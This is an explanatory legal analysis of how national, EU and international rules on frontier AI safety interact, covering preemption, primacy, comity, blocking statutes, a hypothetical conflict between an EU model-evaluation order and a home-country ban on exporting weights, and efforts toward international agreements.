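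California's SB 53 displaces local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act doesn't mention local rules. If New York City adopted a frontier safety ordinance, a developer challenging it would have to persuade a court that the state had implicitly occupied the field or that the ordinance conflicted with the Act. Companies make the same arguments when they claim that federal law preempts state law.

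### Primacy in the European Union

EU law prevails over conflicting national law under a principle called primacy. The Court of Justice established the principle in *Costa v ENEL* (1964), and no treaty article states it. In *Simmenthal* (1978), the Court added that every national judge must set aside a conflicting national law without waiting for parliament to repeal it or a constitutional court to annul it.

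As with preemption, the national law is not repealed and still applies wherever it does not conflict with EU law. Only binding EU rules have primacy, so a Commission guideline or the Code of Practice cannot displace a French statute, though a French court may consult either when interpreting the AI Act.

The AI Act leaves member states little room to regulate frontier safety. It sets harmonised rules for placing general-purpose models on the market, and only the Commission can enforce them. If France required every developer to get a licence from a French agency before offering a frontier model there, a developer that had met its duties under the Act could ask a French court to set the requirement aside. France could respond that the Act's first recital, which rules out unauthorised national restrictions, mentions AI systems but not models. That argument is weak because a national licence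 would defeat the purpose of having one set of rules for the whole market.

Italy's 2025 AI law avoided this problem by providing that it creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the AI Act. It covers other matters, such as criminal penalties for harmful deepfakes.

The Act expressly lets member states go further in a few areas. They can give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, and they can set tighter limits on remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition. The Act does not cover national security. National courts continue to apply their own negligence law to harm caused by AI, so two developers that comply with Article 55 could face different claims for damages in Germany and Spain.

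For frontier models, then, EU law limits stricter national rules much as American technology companies have asked Congress to limit stricter state rules. A member state that finds Article 55 too weak has to persuade the other member states and the European Parliament to amend it.

National constitutional courts accept the primacy of EU law only within limits. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a Court of Justice judgment on the European Central Bank's bond purchases because it considered the judgment to be beyond the EU's powers. The Commission began proceedings against Germany and dropped them in 2021 after the German government gave assurances that it recognised primacy. A developer that ignored the AI Act in the hope of a similar ruling would be taking a very large risk with little chance of success.

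## Conflicts between countries

When binding rules from two countries conflict, each country's courts apply their own law first, and no higher court can overrule them both. A judge may treat a foreign order as a reason for leniency, but does not have to obey it. Both duties can therefore stay binding, and a company may face a penalty whichever one it follows. The company cannot take the conflict to the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states that have accepted its authority.

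### When a country may regulate a foreign company

International law treats making rules differently from enforcing them. The *Lotus* case (1927) arose after a French steamer struck a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule of international law against the prosecution, but it also held that a state may not exercise its power inside another state's territory without permission.

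The European Commission can fine a San Francisco company for breaching the AI Act, but it cannot search the company's office there without American consent. It also cannot count on American courts to collect the fine, because they traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties. The Commission's leverage comes mainly from the company's assets and customers in Europe.

States usually justify their rules on one of three grounds:

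- **Territory.** A state may regulate what happens within its borders. The AI Act relies mostly on this ground, because a provider places its model on the market inside the Union.
- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own citizens and the companies incorporated under its law, even when they act abroad.
- **Effects.** A state may regulate conduct abroad that has consequences at home. South Korea's AI Basic Act does this when it covers foreign conduct that affects Korean users.

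Effects within a country are the most disputed ground for applying its law to conduct abroad. An American appeals court accepted this ground in *Alcoa* (1945), a case about an aluminium cartel formed abroad. In *Intel* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice allowed the Commission to act against conduct with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the Union, even though part of the case concerned computers made in China.

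Critics object that extraterritorial reach, applying a country's law to companies or conduct outside its territory, subjects people to rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. If every country claimed such reach, a developer would also owe duties to governments with which it had almost no connection. But the people a model harms have a similar complaint. If a model built in California shuts down a Belgian hospital, the patients had no vote on California's rules either. Effects within a country are a persuasive ground for applying its law to harm of that kind, but a much weaker one for regulating a model that a few Belgians happen to use.

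American courts presume that a federal law applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to reject a claim by Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia.

### Comity

Comity is the restraint and respect that one country's courts and regulators show towards the law of another. It leaves judges a good deal of discretion, and they often reject a foreign government's objection after considering it.

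In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), several states accused London reinsurers of conspiring with American insurers to restrict the cover available in the United States. The reinsurers replied that their conduct was lawful in Britain, which had its own system for regulating them. The Supreme Court let the case proceed by five votes to four. It reasoned that the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws, because British law did not require them to do what American law prohibited. The dissenters would have weighed each country's interests even when the laws did not directly contradict each other.

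The Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Wood Pulp* (1988). American producers had coordinated the prices they charged European customers and pointed to a US statute that exempted export cartels from American competition law. The court found no conflict with the European ban because the statute permitted such cartels but did not require them. A developer likewise can't excuse a breach of the AI Act by showing that its home country has no similar duty.

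Comity can matter more when a court wants information held abroad. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), people injured in a plane crash in Iowa sought documents from the aircraft's French manufacturers, who argued that French law forbade them to supply these except through a treaty procedure. The US Supreme Court held that the treaty procedure was optional and that the French statute did not remove an American court's power to order disclosure. When deciding whether to order disclosure, judges should weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and which country's interests would suffer more.

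A developer can use those factors to argue for a narrower order, but it can't predict the result with much confidence. American judges have often ordered disclosure despite a foreign prohibition.

### Foreign compulsion

A company has a better defence if a foreign government ordered the conduct. In *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), oil suppliers had stopped selling Venezuelan crude to an American refiner because Venezuela's government told them to. A federal trial court in Delaware accepted that order as a defence to a claim that the suppliers had organised an illegal boycott.

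The US defence of foreign sovereign compulsion is narrow. The Supreme Court has never squarely adopted it, and a company normally needs an actual order backed by a serious penalty, not just an official's encouragement. The defence is strongest for conduct in the country that gave the order, and weak if the company asked its government for the order.

Good faith can reduce the consequences of a breach even if it doesn't excuse it. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company suing to recover assets that the United States had seized during the war could not produce all its bank records without breaking Swiss law. The Supreme Court held that throwing out the claim was too harsh, because the company had made extensive efforts to comply. The trial judge could still draw conclusions against it from the missing records.

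### A government's account of its own law

Courts often need to know what a foreign law requires, and the foreign government may tell them. American buyers of vitamin C sued Chinese manufacturers for fixing prices. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court that Chinese law had required the manufacturers to fix prices, although China had earlier told the World Trade Organization that it had ended its export controls on vitamin C.

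The trial court did not accept the ministry's account, and the buyers won about $147 million. An appeals court reversed the judgment because it considered itself bound by the ministry's statement. In *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a federal court should give such a statement respectful consideration but need not treat it as conclusive. The statement's weight depends on how clear, thorough and well supported it is, who made it and why, how transparent the foreign legal system is, and whether the government has been consistent.

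The manufacturers still won. In 2021 the appeals court studied Chinese law for itself, found that the law had required them to fix prices, and ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity. A developer should therefore supply the text of a foreign order and evidence of how officials apply it, along with any letter from a ministry.

### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute makes it illegal for people or companies to comply with certain foreign laws, which can turn a manageable difference between two countries' laws into a true conflict.

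The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96 in response to American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It forbids EU operators to comply with the American laws listed in its annex and lets them recover damages for losses those laws cause. The Commission can authorise a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage the company's interests or the Union's.

In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to act. Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States, had ended its phone and internet contracts with the Iranian bank's Hamburg branch after the United States restored sanctions. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it did so to obey a listed law, it must prove that it had another motive. The German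 court could still decline to restore the contracts if that would cause the company disproportionate losses. In deciding this, it should consider whether the company had asked the Commission for authorisation.

China's commerce ministry issued counterpart rules in January 2021. They cover foreign laws that unjustifiably stop Chinese people and companies from doing normal business with a third country. A company affected by such a law must report it within 30 days. The ministry can then forbid compliance with it, though the company can apply for an exemption.

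Neither the EU's blocking statute nor China's blocking rules were written for AI safety. The EU statute's annex lists sanctions laws, so a European company could not use the statute to defy an American export order on an AI model unless the European Commission added the relevant law. China's Data Security Law may matter more to developers. It forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If model weights count as data and the Commission counts as such a body, a Chinese developer would need permission before handing over its weights for an EU evaluation.

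### An evaluation order and a ban on transfer

Suppose a developer based outside the EU sells a frontier model there. On 1 March 2027, the Commission uses its power to evaluate models and orders the developer to provide, by 31 March, a copy of the weights on a secure Commission server and remote access to the model with its safety filters off. On 10 March, the developer's home government forbids it to send the weights abroad or let any foreign national use the unfiltered model. Breaking the ban is a crime. European customers may keep using the filtered version.

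The developer should first check whether the conflict is real. If the home government can grant a licence, there is a conflict only if it refuses. The developer should apply at once, because the Commission is unlikely to accept a claim that compliance was impossible from a company that never applied for a licence.

The home ban does not affect every form of access equally.

| Form of access | Value to the evaluators | Under the home government's ban |
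|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights on a Commission server | Fullest, including tests that examine or alter the model | Forbidden |
| Remote use of the unfiltered model | Good for testing what the model can do | Forbidden without a licence |
| Use of the unfiltered model at the developer's home office | Much the same, but under the developer's supervision | Forbidden without a licence, because the evaluators are foreign |
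| Home-country testers run the Commission's tests and send the results | Limited, because the Commission has to trust the testers | Allowed, unless the government also restricts the results |
| Remote use of the filtered version | Shows only what customers can do | Allowed |

The developer can ask the Commission for more time and argue that a less intrusive test would answer its question. For example, the Commission may not need the weights to find out whether the model can write dangerous malware. That argument fails if the Commission wants to examine the model's internal workings.

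The AI Act has no exception for a foreign government's security order, so foreign compulsion is more likely to reduce a fine than to prevent one. The developer would probably find it hard to argue that it did not act intentionally or negligently, because it knew about the Commission's order and chose to obey the foreign one, which looks intentional in the ordinary sense. It could more easily argue for a smaller fine, since a fine must be proportionate.

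The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the order. It has to file within about two months, but filing does not suspend the 31 March deadline. To suspend the deadline, it needs a separate interim order, which requires a plausible case and proof of urgent, serious harm. The threat of prosecution at home would help prove that harm.

The developer should ask its home government for a narrow licence rather than a repeal of the ban. For example, it could propose that three named evaluators use the unfiltered model for two weeks in a monitored room, without copying anything. It can explain that without the licence it could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover and possibly lose its European market. A home court may review the ban, but judges tend to defer to governments on security. The developer could also ask the two governments to negotiate directly, because they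 may be able to agree on terms that neither would accept from a company.

The developer should keep both orders with the dates they arrived, its licence application and the reply, and a local lawyer's opinion on the penalties. It should also record each alternative it offered and the Commission's reason for rejecting it. It should keep its correspondence with the home government, because it may have to prove that it did not encourage the ban. If the ban is secret, the developer should ask that government either for permission to show the Commission the text or to write to the Commission itself.

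The developer can resolve the conflict by giving the Commission narrower access, if that is enough to answer the Commission's question. If it isn't, the developer needs a licence from its home government. If the government refuses and the Commission insists on full access, the developer has to leave a market or break one of the laws. It will usually leave the EU, because its staff, computers and corporate registration are in its home country.

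Paying the fine and staying in the EU market might not work, because the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. Leaving the market would not erase an earlier breach either. If the developer missed the deadline on 31 March and withdrew the model on 15 April, the Commission could still try to fine it for the period in between.

### The nearest real cases

No court appears to have decided such a case for a frontier model by early December 2026. But the American export directive of June 2026 shows that a home government might realistically impose a ban. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the directive barred foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

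Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, says the company did this because it could not reliably screen users by nationality. A directive this broad would have stopped a European official from testing either model, even at the company's office in California.

The grounds for the directive would have been hard to explain to another regulator. Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reports that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, and Hoefer notes that the government sent it as an unpublished letter. Anthropic obeyed but objected. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and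 grounded in technical facts". Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls within three weeks and never publicly explained them.

Hoefer also asks what is being exported when a customer abroad sends prompts to a model on an American server. It could be the weights, the computation or the capability. A developer needs the answer to know which forms of access require a licence. It can offer remote testing freely if only the weights are controlled, but not if each response counts as an export. Hoefer worries that officials are settling the question through individual enforcement decisions, without the public consultation that usually precedes a rule.

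Courts came closer to resolving a conflict over access to emails stored abroad. In 2013 an American judge issued a warrant for messages that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that the statute behind the warrant did not reach data abroad. In 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data in their control wherever they store it. The Court then dismissed the case as moot.

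The Act also helps avoid conflicts by allowing the United States to make agreements with approved foreign governments. These governments can then request data directly from American companies, which can disclose it without breaking the American law that would otherwise forbid this. An agreement with the United Kingdom has been in force since October 2022. A similar agreement for AI could allow named government institutes to test models from companies in each other's countries under agreed security rules. The developer in the example would then not need a special licence or a lawsuit.

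### Mutual recognition and shared standards

Under mutual recognition, countries accept tests, inspections or reports made under each other's systems. Since 2019, for example, American and EU regulators have been able to rely on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people. Each side keeps its own law, but a factory doesn't have to undergo the same inspection twice.

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a foreign testing body can assess high-risk AI systems if its country has an agreement with the Union and the body meets equivalent requirements. The article does not cover the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models. The Commission could still consider a foreign institute's results as evidence, but it would not have to accept them.

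Recognition is easier when the rules are alike. CSIS found four measures in all nine of the frontier AI texts it compared: a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment and risk mitigation. It also found that EU rules cover more models, kinds of risk and harms than any current US state law. A European assessment might therefore satisfy a US state more easily than a US report would satisfy the EU, because the US report may not cover large-scale manipulation.

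The GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that federal legislation based on the state laws could follow a template "that Brussels would recognize". Its comparison rests mainly on the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which resemble ordinary product safety law, and it concedes that general-purpose AI does not fit that approach. The similarity therefore helps a frontier developer less than it first appears to.

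Shared standards can reduce differences between countries before they negotiate recognition of each other's safety tests. ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, deals with how a company organises its work, so two governments could both accept a company's certificate and still disagree about whether its model can help someone build a weapon. To recognise each other's tests, they would have to agree on the tasks, the conditions and the score that counts as dangerous.

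Neither tool would fully solve the problem in the access example. If the Commission trusted the home country's institute, it could accept the institute's results without asking for the weights. If it doubted the institute's independence, it would want its own evaluators to run the test, even with a shared test method.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 and was the only signatory to have done so as of late October.

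The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, as Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report, explains. The EU's ratification does not count toward those three because the EU is not a member, so four more are needed, including at least three from member states.

Portfolio notes that under the law of treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's object and purpose. This is far less than a duty to carry it out. The report draws on work by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing somewhat improves a government's reputation, while ratification may require parliamentary approval and new domestic rules. Some governments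 may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would monitor the convention and could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate.

Even once in force, the convention will bind states rather than developers. Its articles repeatedly begin "Each Party shall" (Council of Europe, 2024). A state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working for them. It must also address the risks from other companies, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice by the time it ratifies.

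The declarations so far differ on how the treaty will apply to private actors. The EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply them to private actors, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures. Two countries could therefore both comply with the treaty and still regulate the same company quite differently. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

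The convention's provisions impose duties on states, so the five-tier method assigns them no tier for a developer. A company in the EU already has duties under the AI Act, and ratifying the convention did not add to them.

Some provisions could lead to new national rules. Under Article 16 of the Council of Europe's text, states must require testing before an AI system's first use "where appropriate", and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. States must report on what they have done within two years of joining, and exchange useful information about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks found in research or the private sector.

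The convention would not settle the access dispute. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research on systems not yet available for use is mostly exempt. The Council of Europe's explanatory report says the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. The home government could therefore join the convention and keep its ban.

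### The EU's push for a global agreement

The EU tried again to reach a wider agreement in November 2026. Its leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. According to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), European Council President António Costa stressed the need for supervision and international cooperation and said that the EU would return to the subject in February 2027. Three days after the Dublin discussion, the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026) reported that Brussels thought a deal was easier to reach after the American elections.

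According to Uuk's summary of the report, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global governance with the new Congress, though she expected it to take time. Technology ministers took up the subject on 1 December. Hungary's minister said the EU should speak with one voice and initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, relaying a Politico report.

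President Trump is the most obvious obstacle to an international agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, at talks in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while China's president, Xi Jinping, called for AI to remain under human control. Xi supports cooperation, but China may not accept inspections, and an agreement without the United States would leave out several of the leading developers.

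Congress cannot make up for the president's refusal, because only the president can conclude a treaty for the United States. Two thirds of the senators voting must also consent, which means 67 if every senator votes, more than the Democrats will have in the new Senate. Some international agreements need only ordinary majorities in both chambers, but these still require the president's cooperation. Congress could pass a statute recognising foreign safety tests, though Trump could veto it.

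European governments also have mixed aims. Much of the Dublin meeting was about investment and catching up in AI, and von der Leyen estimated that Europe's plans for technological independence would need at least €500 billion. A government trying to build its own leading developers may hesitate to accept limits that its competitors could evade.

Verification could be harder still, because a body that checks developers' claims about computing power and test results may need access to models that governments regard as security assets. Civil society groups and researchers have asked the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada proposed, and to build its own capacity to check such claims. Governments might agree sooner to share incident reports, which would require less of them, but such an agreement would not oblige any government to let foreign evaluators test a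 model.
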